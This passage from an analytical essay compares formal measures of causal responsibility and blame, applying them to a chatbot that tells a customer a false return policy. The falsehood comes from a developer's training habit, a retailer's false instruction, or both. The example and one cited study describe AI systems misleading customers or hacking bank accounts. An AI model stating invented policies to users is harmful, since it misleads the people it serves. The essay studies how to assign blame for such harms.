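The measure also lets a developer with a harmful model reduce its blame in some cases by expecting its customers to be dishonest. Let p be the probability that the developer assigns to the false instruction. Its blame is p in the both-needed case, 1 − p/2 in the either-enough case and 1 − p in the backup case. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the developer's blame rises from 0.05 to 0.5 in the first case, but falls from 0.975 to 0.75 in the second and from 0.95 to 0.5 in the third. The arithmetic behind these falls is right, since the developer's own contribution is less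 likely to be decisive when p is higher, but the result is hard to accept as a moral judgment.

### Whose beliefs count

The formula works with any epistemic state, so whoever applies it has to choose one. Chockler and Halpern list three candidates: what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed before acting, and what it believed afterwards. They cite H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, according to which different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant.

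Their main example is a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about the danger, so the drug was not fatal in any situation he considered possible. Relative to his actual beliefs, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he would then have had, his degree of blame is quite high.

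In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the example, the doctor's ignorance is less excusable because he was too lazy to read literature sent to him that specifically warned about patients with this patient's heart condition. They also describe a driver who runs over a pedestrian after drinking several bottles of beer. The driver may sincerely have thought an accident unlikely, but they say we clearly don't want to use his probability to judge his blame. The doctor failed to collect easily available information, while the driver more likely showed poor judgment, since most people know that drinking makes driving dangerous. A standard based on what someone should have believed has to cover both failures.

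Halpern suggests that an agent's actual beliefs matter for judging intent, and that the beliefs the agent should have had may be more appropriate for assessing liability.

Degree of blame can also change when it is calculated from beliefs held after the event. Chockler and Halpern adapt an example from Glenn Shafer in which Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone falls ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will cause Glenn to catch a cold, so Joe's degree of blame is 0.1 and the expected cost of his spraying is $30. Then Glenn catches a cold. Of every 30 people who would catch a cold after the spraying, 20 would have caught it anyway, so the probability that the spraying caused Glenn's cold is 1/3. Joe's degree of blame therefore rises to 1/3, which suggests damages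 of $100.

Blame in the chatbot example changes in a similar way. When both factors are needed, each party can infer from the customer's false belief that the other factor was present, so the blame of both rises to 1. In the either-enough and backup cases, the developer can infer nothing about the instruction, because its model would have misled the customer anyway. Its blame stays at 0.975 and 0.95 respectively until it sees what the retailer wrote, and then drops to 1/2 and 0. As Halpern points out, once an agent knows all the facts, its degree of blame equals its degree of responsibility.

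He recommends that agents use their earlier beliefs to decide whether to act, and their later ones to work out their blame given what has happened. The later beliefs seem a poor basis for judging the decision, though, because they include facts the agent could not have known when it decided.

### What should the developer and operator have known?

If blame depended only on an agent's actual beliefs, a developer could lower its blame by not testing its model. The developer might then never consider that training had left the model prone to false claims, and its degree of blame would be 0, like the doctor's.

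Some evidence suggests that people don't blame a developer less for this kind of ignorance. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US about a fictional AI system that hacked bank accounts. Some participants read that the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. Others read that the developer had skipped the tests. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the developer. However, the user asked for hacking in the first story and only for money in the second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

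One source of what an operator should have known is the *system card*, the developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A retailer that had read such a warning could not reasonably conclude from a few good test conversations that its chatbot would never invent a policy. But the retailer could not determine from the warning whether the probability should be 0.8 or 0.08.

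In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where its standing instructions include safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no standing instructions. Operators who read this know that what they write can change how safely the model behaves. The finding is weaker evidence about the retailer's case, since Anthropic was testing safety instructions and harmful requests, and the retailer wrote a false statement about returns. A developer that has measured the effect of good instructions should probably expect bad ones to have an effect too.

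The retailer could also have tested the chatbot, much as the doctor could have measured the patient's blood pressure. It could have asked about returns with and without the instruction and learned that T = 1. Its degree of blame would then be 1 in the both-needed case, 1/2 in the either-enough case and 1 in the backup case, the same as its degree of responsibility. So if we hold an agent to everything that a thorough investigation would have revealed, blame may no longer differ from responsibility. The developer had no equivalent test, because the instruction did not yet exist when it trained the model. It could only estimate how operators in general would behave.

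### Does the choice of beliefs decide the verdict?

One objection is that the measure doesn't tell us how to choose the epistemic state, which is the hard part. In the both-needed case, the developer's blame equals p, so whoever chooses the probability also chooses the degree of blame. The objection is weaker in the other cases, at least if both parties know how T and I combine. In the either-enough case, each party's blame is at least 1/2, whatever it believes about the other. In the backup case, the operator's blame is 1 whatever it believes about the training, unless we rule out the silent habit.

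Chockler and Halpern accept that the choice of epistemic state matters, and say that in the doctor's case it is the lawyer's job to convince the court which one is appropriate. Lawyers disagree about this. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts two ways of attributing responsibility when an AI agent does harm. Models based on intention and culpability require "actual knowledge and awareness of the particular facts", while under models based on risk and negligence, a party should understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. The procedure starts with choosing between them, before anyone evaluates what the parties did.

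A measure of responsibility can also use what a party could reasonably have foreseen instead of what it actually knew. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party in the deployment chain a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its causal contribution "under reasonable foreseeability". Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, so the total is always 1. A party then can't defend itself by saying it didn't know, but people can still disagree about what was reasonably foreseeable.

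The comparison with law fairly answers the charge that the measure is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the numbers any easier to find. Courts have precedents about what a reasonable person would foresee, and the formula has nothing similar. The formula is mostly useful for showing how much a disagreement about beliefs matters. If two people disagree by 0.1 about the probability the developer should have assigned to the instruction, they disagree by 0.1 about the developer's blame when both factors were needed, but by only 0.05 when either was enough.

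Chockler notes that the law does not agree with the structural definitions of cause, responsibility and blame, but she thinks they suit legal inquiry, where it is natural to ask what people knew or should have known. She and three co-authors applied causal models to the case of Baby P, a child who died from neglect and abuse that social services and an examining doctor had missed. They used the models to separate what each party knew from what it did not know, and to try to quantify each party's blame.

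A company's actual beliefs can be hard to establish. Halpern observes that corporations often try to hide what they knew, and when, by deleting emails or failing to keep documents. This is a practical reason to base blame on what a developer or operator should have believed, because published warnings and the results of a repeatable test remain available even if the company's own records do not.

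## Degree of blameworthiness: raising the probability of harm, discounted by cost

An agent's degree of blame depends on what the agent believed, but not on what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, but he did nothing and Tom died. If Bob knew all this, his degree of blame for Tom's death is 1, yet we don't usually blame people for refusing to give up their lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this case to argue that blame should be lower when the alternative is costly, so they discount their degree of blameworthiness by cost. Apart from this discount, it depends only on how likely the outcome was under each of the agent's options, not on whether the agent actually caused it.

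### Probability, cost and N

The measure uses the same kind of epistemic state as the degree of blame and adds a utility function, which scores how good each possible world is.

Let *a* be what the agent did and *a′* something else it could have done. The first step is to compare the probabilities of the outcome under the two acts:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a′*))

If the outcome was at least as likely under the alternative, δ is 0. When the difference is positive, it equals the Eells measure of causal strength, as Beckers (2023) notes in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*.

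The second step is to find the cost of each act, *c*(*a*) and *c*(*a′*). The analyst chooses variables that describe the burdens of acting, such as time, mental effort, emotional strain or danger. The cost of an act is the utility the agent should expect to lose through those variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of variables depends partly on who builds the model.

The third step turns the costs into a discount. The assessor chooses a number N, larger than the cost of any available act, and multiplies δ by the *mitigation factor*:

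(N − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / N

The factor is 1, meaning no discount, if the alternative costs no more than the act, and it falls as the extra cost rises. Costs hardly matter if N is very large, but if N is just above the largest cost, the agent gets almost no blame for not choosing the costliest alternative.

Finally, we repeat the calculation for every alternative and keep the highest result, which is the act's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome.

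For Bob, δ is 1, because Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live otherwise. If dying costs Bob 90 and doing nothing costs him 0, his blameworthiness is 0.1 when N is 100 and 0.91 when N is 1,000. So the formula gives the intuitive verdict, that Bob deserves little blame, only if the assessor has already chosen an N not much larger than the cost of Bob's death.

Another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples shows why blameworthiness has to be measured for a particular outcome. Six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. He does nothing. For the five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0. For the sixth, it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, before any discount for the effort of pulling the lever. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think measuring blame by outcome fits legal practice, since a prosecutor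 deciding on charges typically considers which outcomes the defendant is to blame for.

The word "blameworthiness" can be misleading here. In the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count him as fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think he acted reasonably. They acknowledge that others might call him "responsible" instead, and they define intention separately. The score also depends only on the prospects at the moment of acting, so a developer's blameworthiness for misleading a customer is the same whether or not any customer was actually misled.

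### The chatbot with costs added

The developer still assigns a probability of 0.05 to the false instruction, and the operator still assigns 0.8 to the trained habit.

When both factors are needed, the probability that the customer ends up with the false belief is 0.05 if the developer trains the model badly and 0 if the developer trains it well. The developer's δ is therefore 0.05. By the same reasoning, the operator's δ is 0.8.

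When either factor is enough, bad training makes the false belief certain. With good training, only the operator can cause the false belief, which happens with probability 0.05, so the developer's δ is 0.95. A false instruction raises the probability of the false belief from 0.8 to 1, so the operator's δ is 0.2. The backup case gives the same two values of δ because each combination of T and I produces the same belief in both cases.

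Suppose that retraining the model to remove the habit would have cost the developer 60 units more than what it actually did, and that a neutral instruction would have cost the operator 5 units more than the false one. With N = 100, the mitigation factors are 0.4 for the developer and 0.95 for the operator.

| Case | Party | δ | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | Developer | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
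| Both-needed | Operator | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Either-enough or backup | Developer | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Either-enough or backup | Operator | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

In the either-enough case, the developer's score is twice the operator's when N is 100 and about four and a half times as high when N is 1,000. The facts and beliefs are the same in both columns, and only the weight given to cost differs.

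The choice of N can also change which party scores higher. The definition requires only that N be larger than every cost, so any value above 60 is allowed here. In the either-enough case, the operator scores higher if N is below about 75. With N = 65, for example, the developer scores 0.07 and the operator 0.18. In the both-needed case, the operator scores higher whatever N is, because the developer has a much smaller δ and a larger discount.

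### Why blameworthiness differs from degree of blame

With costs set aside, the two measures agree in some cases and are far apart in others.

| Case | Developer: degree of blame | Developer: δ | Operator: degree of blame | Operator: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either-enough | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Backup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 |

The differences come from situations in which the other party's factor is also present. In the either-enough case, the false belief is overdetermined in such a situation. Half of the situation's probability counts toward a party's degree of blame, because one change elsewhere would make the party's act decisive. None of it counts toward δ, because changing that act alone would not have helped the customer. The operator gave such a situation a probability of 0.8, so its δ is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 lower than its degree of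 blame. The developer gave it a probability of only 0.05, so the difference is 0.025.

In these examples, δ is the probability that the act would pass the but-for test. The two measures can agree exactly when nothing is overdetermined. For instance, each member of the firing squad with one live bullet gets 1/10 on both.

In the backup case, the operator's degree of blame was 1 because of the strange contingency in which the trained habit is present but inactive. Blameworthiness compares only what the agent could have done, so it doesn't rely on that contingency. But this also means δ can't distinguish the backup case from the either-enough case, even though in the backup case the instruction alone produced the sentence the customer read.

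The operator's score of 0.2 is hard to accept. The retailer told its chatbot to state a false return period, yet it scores low because it thought the chatbot would probably have stated one anyway. The developer can benefit in the same way. If it raises its estimate of the probability of a false instruction from 0.05 to 0.5, its δ in the either-enough case falls from 0.95 to 0.5, while its degree of blame falls only from 0.975 to 0.75. If each party were certain of the other's contribution, both would score 0, a problem Beckers's account is meant to solve.

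Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, also measure responsibility by how much an act raises the probability of an outcome, but they generally refuse to assign probabilities to what other agents will do. They argue that such probabilities let people evade responsibility they deserve. For example, a soldier in a firing squad could point out that somebody else was very likely to shoot. In their view, beliefs about what others will probably do may affect how responsible people feel, but not how responsible an ideal observer should judge them to be.

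For the chatbot, this would mean discarding the 0.05 and the 0.8. An assessor could then say only that the developer's training determines whether the harm occurs under one possible instruction and has no effect on it under the other. That closes the loophole, but it also removes the reason for blaming the developer less in the both-needed case, where it had little reason to expect a dishonest operator.

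Dropping actual causation makes the measure much easier to compute, because there is no need to search through contingencies. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible and the number of acts available. But the number of situations may double with each added yes-or-no variable. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a system that learns the probabilities from data and skips impossible combinations of values. In their largest model, with 23 variables, only 180 of about 8.4 million combinations were possible.

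### Should lost profit reduce blame?

The developer's excuse is that retraining would have cost it 60, whereas Bob's was that he would have died. The 60 might include engineers' wages, computing time and revenue lost through a later release. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give effort, time, emotional strain and death as examples of cost, but they do not say whether lost profit counts.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, let savings of this kind reduce blame. They consider an organisation that replaces human decision-makers with an AI system that passes only the cases it is unsure about to a human. This is cheaper but may lead to more mistakes. In their version, δ measures the increase in mistakes, and they replace the factor containing N with a discount based on the expected cost of a decision under each arrangement. They justify the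 discount by observing that organisations often change how they make decisions to cut costs or work more efficiently. That motive explains why an organisation would accept more mistakes, but not why the people harmed by them should blame it less.

If the false return period attracts customers, so that a neutral instruction would cost the retailer 50 instead of 5, the retailer's blameworthiness in the both-needed case drops from 0.76 to 0.40 (with N = 100). The retailer is then less to blame the more profitable its deception is, which can't be right.

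There is little experimental evidence on how commercial motives affect blame. In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, a developer knew its system could attack banks but released it to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer's blame at 77.8 out of 100 on average, so they clearly did not treat the race to market as much of an excuse. But no story described a developer with the same knowledge and a different motive, so the experiment does not show whether or how the motive affected blame.

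One could repair the measure by counting the burden of doing the right thing as a cost, but not the lost gains of doing the wrong thing. Engineers' wages would count as a cost of retraining, but sales won with a false promise would not count as a cost of honesty. The assessor can make this distinction when choosing the cost variables, but the formula does not require it, and some costs are hard to classify. If retraining delays a release by three months, the lost revenue is partly a burden of taking care and partly a gain the developer would have made by not taking care.

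The choice of cost variables also matters outside business. Hammond and Belle calculate cost from the expected utility of all the recorded outcomes, including other people's survival. In one of their trolley scenarios, about a hundred people are on the main track and the agent's family may be on the side track. When the probability that the family is there rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's blameworthiness for letting the hundred die falls from 0.153 to 0.110. By this method, the agent in the ordinary trolley problem would also get a discount for killing one person, because five would otherwise have died, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave him no discount.

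Beckers keeps costs out of responsibility and leaves them for a later judgment of blame or praise. A similar separation would help here. If an assessor reports δ before applying any discount, readers can see that the retailer raised the probability of a false belief by 0.8 and decide for themselves whether lost sales are any excuse.

### Can one N serve two companies?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness for one agent at a time and expect N to vary with the situation. Comparing a developer with an operator raises the question of whether both should get the same N, which does not come up in their single-agent examples.

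Suppose retraining costs one company $6 million, while rewording the instruction costs a small retailer $500 worth of time. A shared N has to be larger than $6 million, so the retailer's discount is less than 0.01%. The retailer's cost then barely reduces its blame, even if it would struggle to bear that cost, only because the other company's cost is so large.

We could give each company its own N, based on what it can afford. Going back to the original units, let N be 1,000 for a rich developer and 10 for the operator, a struggling shop. In the either-enough case, the developer scores 0.89 and the operator 0.10. In the both-needed case, the developer scores 0.05 and the operator 0.40. These scores take each company's means into account, but people can now dispute two values of N instead of one.

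Published versions of the measure don't settle how to choose N. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which restates the definition for games with several players, calculates cost separately for each player but takes the counterpart of N as "a given measure of cost-sensitivity". Hammond and Belle rescale utilities to between 0 and 1 and usually set N to 1. This is convenient for one decision-maker, but applying it to two companies would mean assuming that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to both, which is doubtful when one is a corner shop and the other a large AI developer.

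It may help to think of N as the extra cost at which an agent would be completely excused. On this reading, N should depend on how bad the outcome is, since we expect people to bear more to prevent a death than to prevent a misunderstanding about returns. No other term in the formula can reflect severity, because δ measures only how likely the outcome is. The reading fits the definition imperfectly, though, because N must be larger than the cost of every available act. No cost can therefore excuse an agent completely, and even Bob keeps a little blame for Tom's death.

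### Which alternatives count

The final score is the highest blameworthiness that any alternative gives after the discount. That alternative may not be the one that would have prevented the most harm. Suppose the developer could also have applied a patch that costs 10 and stops the habit half the time. In the either-enough case, the probability of the false belief would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/2 = 0.525, so δ relative to the patch is 0.475. With N = 100, the patch gives a blameworthiness of 0.43, compared with 0.38 from retraining, so the patch sets the developer's score. With N = 1,000, retraining gives the higher value and sets the score.

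This seems sensible, because a developer that could not afford a full repair may still be to blame for skipping a cheap partial one. But adding an option to the list can never lower the score and may raise it, so the choice of options needs justifying. Otherwise, an accuser could raise the score by listing options that the developer had no good reason to consider.

In one of Hammond and Belle's examples, a trolley is heading towards five people, one person is on the side track, and the switch works with probability 0.6. Compared with doing nothing, flipping the switch brings no blame for the deaths of the five, because it can only help them. But its overall blameworthiness for their deaths is 0.307, because the agent could have jumped in front of the trolley and saved everyone. The agent is thus blamed for not sacrificing itself, which is awkward because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced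 costs to avoid blaming Bob for the same thing. The cost discount is weaker here because the utility of the lives saved offsets much of the cost of the agent's own death.

For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare the act with a default, usually doing nothing or doing what people expect. Otherwise Bob would deserve full credit for Tom's survival on any day when he could have shot Tom and didn't. Using a default for blame would make those judgments less demanding. If the default were the industry's usual training, and that training also produced the habit, the developer's δ would be 0, so an entire industry could excuse itself by being equally careless. For blame, it seems better to take the maximum over options that the developer knew about or should have known about.

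### What the assessor has to supply

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount "somewhat subjective" and let the assessor use whichever probabilities seem most appropriate, including those the agent should have had. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, similarly allow the cost function to be the agent's own or society's. Anyone applying the definition has to state which.

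This is a reasonable defence of a definition, but it limits what anyone can conclude from a score. "The developer's blameworthiness is 0.38" means little without the probabilities, the costs, the list of alternatives and N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that real agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that people would be far from agreeing on those of a "reasonable" person. They suggest studying what happens with a set of probability distributions instead of one.

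In the chatbot example, suppose assessors agree only that the developer should have put the probability of a false instruction somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5. With N = 100, the developer's score lies between 0.02 and 0.20 when both factors are needed, well below the operator's 0.76. When either factor is enough, it lies between 0.20 and 0.38, above the operator's 0.19. So the assessors can agree on who is more to blame in each case without agreeing on the probability. But if they also disagree about N, they may rank the two differently in the second case, because with N = 65 the operator scores higher across the whole probability range.

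## Requiring both causation and avoidability: Braham and van Hees, and Beckers

In the either-enough case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns neither company any blame if each is certain what the other will do. Suppose the retailer has shown the developer its draft instructions, and the developer has told the retailer how the model will behave. Each company then knows that the customer will hold the false belief whatever it does itself, so δ is 0 for both, even though both knowingly misled the customer.

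Beckers raises the same problem with assassins who each believe that the other will shoot. Neither can change the probability of the victim's death, so a definition based on that probability makes nobody responsible, which he calls unacceptable.

Some researchers keep the test that produces this result. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) holds an agent responsible only if the agent could have prevented the outcome. Its opening example is a car that braked at a yellow light and was hit by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. The test sensibly excuses the lorry's driver, but it also excuses both the developer and the retailer. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls an outcome a "gap" if no agent is responsible for it, and defines when a decision procedure has no gaps.

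Braham and van Hees, and later Beckers, change the test instead. On their accounts, an agent can be responsible for an outcome it could not have prevented, provided it could have avoided *causing* it. (Another repair is to ask what the two companies could have done by coordinating.)

### Control, cause and belief

Beckers puts the competing definitions into one schema. An agent who performs an act is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

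- **Control.** The agent had control over the act.
- **Causation.** The act caused the outcome.
- **Belief.** The agent believed it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by doing something else.

The third condition uses the word "responsible", so the schema is circular until someone specifies what the agent had to believe it could avoid. Beckers assumes the first condition is met, counting whatever a correctly running program does as under its control. The disagreements are about the second and third conditions.

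### Braham and van Hees: avoiding being a cause

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (a 2009 working paper, published in final form in *Mind* in 2012), Braham and van Hees use the legal scholar Richard Wright's test of causation. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS), meaning that it belongs to a set of events that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it.

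For example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. No single walker was needed, but any two form a sufficient set that would fail if either let go. All three therefore helped to cause the rescue. In the either-enough case, the training and the instruction each form a sufficient set alone, so both are causes.

Braham and van Hees then ask whether the agent had a reasonable way to avoid being a cause. An option's *avoidance potential* is the number of situations in which choosing it would not cause the outcome, counting only situations that could arise if the other agents act rationally on their preferences. An agent is responsible if its act caused the outcome and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

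In their example of two snipers, the second is certain to shoot, so the first cannot save the victim. But the first also shoots, and he could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire, so he is responsible. This also applies to the two companies. When the retailer is certain to write the false instruction, the avoidance potential is 0 for bad training and 1 for good training. The retailer's options differ in the same way, so both companies are responsible.

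Braham and van Hees use the word "reasonable" to play the role that costs play in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. If a carjacker takes a car at gunpoint and uses it in a bank robbery, the driver is not responsible for the people injured in the robbery, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life. Using reasonableness avoids having to choose N, but it makes the excuse all or nothing. A developer that could not reasonably have afforded retraining would have no responsibility at all. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what counts as reasonable.

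### From NESS to CNESS

Braham and van Hees model a situation as a game in which the agents' strategies together determine the outcome, with no steps in between. In the chatbot example, the backup case therefore looks the same as the either-enough case, and the training counts as a cause in both.

Braham and van Hees acknowledge a similar difficulty. One assassin poisons the victim in the morning, and another plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if the first has not used the poison. The second never fires, but his strategy passes the test because it was sufficient for the death. The trained habit in the backup case resembles this conditional plan. Braham and van Hees suggest modelling such cases as games with successive moves, but do not pursue this.

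Beckers uses causal models, which can represent the steps. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), he builds his definition in three stages:

1. X = x *directly NESS-causes* Y = y if both happened and there are other actual values W = w such that X = x and W = w together guarantee Y = y, whatever values the remaining variables take, while W = w alone does not.
2. X = x *NESS-causes* Y = y along a path if each step on the path directly NESS-causes the next.
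3. X = x *CNESS-causes* Y = y if it NESS-causes it along some path, and there is an alternative value x′ that would not have NESS-caused Y = y along that path or any part of it.

The C stands for "counterfactual". The definition needs the third stage because chains of NESS causes can give absurd results. Suppose the retailer in the backup case writes an honest instruction (I = 0). The instruction's route is then inactive (SI = 0), which lets the habit act (ST = 1) and produce the false statement. Each step directly NESS-causes the next, so the honest instruction NESS-causes the customer's false belief.

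The honest instruction does not CNESS-cause the belief. The only alternative, a dishonest instruction, would have produced the belief through SI and S, which are both already on the honest instruction's path. That alternative therefore fails the third stage.

When the retailer does write the false instruction, the comparison is reversed. The instruction works through SI and S, while its absence would have worked through SI, ST and S. The false instruction is a CNESS cause because ST is on the second route but not the first. The training is not a cause, because the habit has no effect when SI = 1.

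The details of the path matter in CNESS, but an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens ignored them. In the problem case for that definition, a trainee assassin shoots the victim, and a supervisor would have shot if the trainee had lost his nerve. The earlier definition did not count the trainee's shot as a cause, since the victim would have died whether or not he shot. CNESS counts the shot as a cause because the two routes to the death differ.

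Under this solution, the verdict depends on which steps get their own variables. In *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (Beckers, 2019), Jones injects a patient he dislikes with a drug that triggers a fatal allergy, unaware that the patient would otherwise have died of a disease. Beckers objected that the Halpern-Pearl definition does not count the injection as a cause of death here, but does if the alternative path to death includes an extra variable, such as a gunman waiting behind a curtain.

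CNESS has the same defect. The injection is a cause if the model includes a variable for the gunman. If the model omits that variable, not injecting leads directly to death, and that route adds no variable to the actual one, so the injection is not a cause. Similarly, if we removed ST from the backup case and wrote S = SI or (T and not I), the retailer's instruction would stop being a cause and the training would not become one, so neither company would be responsible.

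### The gun that nobody fired

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition also identifies the instruction as the only cause in the backup case. One of Beckers's reasons for using a different definition is a variant of the prisoner example. In the original, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. In the variant, C shoots only because B does not.

The modified definition now makes A's loading part of a cause. If A had not loaded the gun and B had fired it, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so A's loading and B's not firing are a cause only together. Beckers finds this wrong, because nobody fired the gun that A loaded in either version. Under CNESS, A's loading is not a cause in either version, because it could only be part of a sufficient set that also included B's shot.

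The same difference affects a developer whose model would have obeyed a false instruction if someone had written one. If the chatbot consulted an out-of-date policy document only because it had no such instruction, the modified definition counts the model's obedience as part of a cause of the false belief, while CNESS, more sensibly, does not.

Beckers takes a second objection from Rosenberg and Glymour's 2018 review of Halpern's book. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one bullet would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because nobody else would have acted if he had not, whereas under CNESS every shooter is a cause.

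### The bomb with two switches

Braham and van Hees's remaining condition, in Beckers's translation, is that the agent failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead use the probability of the outcome itself. Beckers constructs a case in which the two criteria conflict.

A bomb has three detonators and two switches. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second works if only switch 2 is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. The first assassin controls switch 1, and the second controls switch 2. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. The first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

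The second assassin raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and his act caused it. But he also minimised his probability of being a cause:

- With switch 2 on, he causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If switch 1 is on, the third detonator sets off the bomb without his help.
- With switch 2 off, he causes the explosion if switch 1 is on, which has a probability of 0.6. The first detonator needs switch 2 to be off, so leaving it off helps to set off the bomb, even though the third detonator would have done so anyway.

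Braham and van Hees's condition would therefore excuse him, which is clearly wrong. Beckers concludes that avoiding the outcome matters more than avoiding being its cause. This conflict does not arise in the three chatbot cases, because good training and an honest instruction never CNESS-cause the false belief.

### Beckers's definition and formula

Beckers combines the two conditions. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its act CNESS-caused it and, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative

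1. would have made the outcome less likely, or
2. would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The second clause covers the two companies that are each certain of what the other will do. Good training would have lowered the developer's probability of causing the false belief from 1 to 0, even though the belief itself would have been no less likely.

That clause creates a new problem because it requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. If a marksman who hits 99% of the time takes the place of one who never misses, and kills the prisoner, he has lowered the probability of death from 1 to 0.99 by stepping in. Neither clause then applies, so he is not responsible. He would have been responsible if his aim were perfect, but such a small difference in probability should not decide whether he is.

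For the degree of responsibility, we first find the best alternative, a″. It is the act that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. If the agent is responsible at all, its degree of responsibility for doing *a* is

d = [Pr(outcome if *a*) − Pr(outcome if *a″*)] + α × max(0, Pr(*a* causes outcome) − Pr(*a″* causes outcome))

If the agent is not responsible, d is 0. The first bracket is δ relative to the best alternative. The second difference measures how much the agent raised its own probability of being a cause, and α weights this difference.

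The table shows the chatbot scores, first under the earlier beliefs (0.05 for the false instruction and 0.8 for the trained habit), then with each party certain of the other.

| Case | Developer, earlier beliefs | Operator, earlier beliefs | Developer, certain | Operator, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 0.05 + 0.05α | 0.8 + 0.8α | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Either-enough | 0.95 + α | 0.2 + α | α | α |
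| Backup | 0 | 0.2 + α | 0 | α |

In the either-enough case, a developer can still lower its score by expecting dishonest customers, but never below α. This improves on δ, which falls to 0.

### What α leaves open

Beckers says only that α expresses the relative importance of the two differences, and he proposes no value for it. He therefore shows that the two companies are responsible in the either-enough case, but not how responsible they are. Each company's degree of responsibility is 0.1 if α = 0.1 and 1 if α = 1.

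Dividing Beckers's scores by the highest possible score, 1 + α, makes the maximum 1. With α = 1, two parties that are each certain what the other will do then score 1 each in the both-needed case and 1/2 each in the either-enough case. In the backup case, the developer scores 0 and the operator 1/2. Alechina and colleagues' restated measure gives the same degrees of responsibility in all three cases. The two measures differ for larger groups. If ten marksmen fire at once and any one bullet is enough, the restated measure gives each 1/10, while Beckers's formula still gives each 1/2.

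A large α undermines the lesson of the bomb example. If α is above 3, the retailer, with the beliefs given earlier, scores higher in the either-enough case, where it thought the false belief would probably arise anyway, than in the both-needed case, where it thought the false belief would probably depend on its instruction. The chance of being a cause then outweighs the effect on the outcome, although Beckers wanted to put the effect first. This is a reason to keep α small, but it does not determine a particular value.

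Experiments on people's judgments do not settle the value of α either. Beckers cites Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), who found that people hold the agent who acted typically more responsible when either of two acts is enough, and the agent who acted atypically more responsible when both are needed. His formula gives the same reversal. The habit was to be expected and the false instruction was not, so the developer scores higher when either is enough and lower when both are needed. But the reversal appears even with α = 0, so it supports only the first part of the formula.

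### Does preemption excuse the developer?

In the backup case, the developer scores 0 regardless of what it foresaw or the value of α, because its training did not cause this customer's false belief. Beckers says that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is not responsible for the death, but that his act "is of course still blameworthy". In his 2019 talk, Beckers specifies that the blame is for attempting to kill.

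This is consistent with his view that blame for an outcome requires responsibility for it, because the assassin is to blame for the attempt and not for the death. A developer could likewise be to blame for releasing a model that makes up policies, but not for what this customer believed. The comparison is imperfect because the assassin was trying to kill, while the developer may only have been careless.

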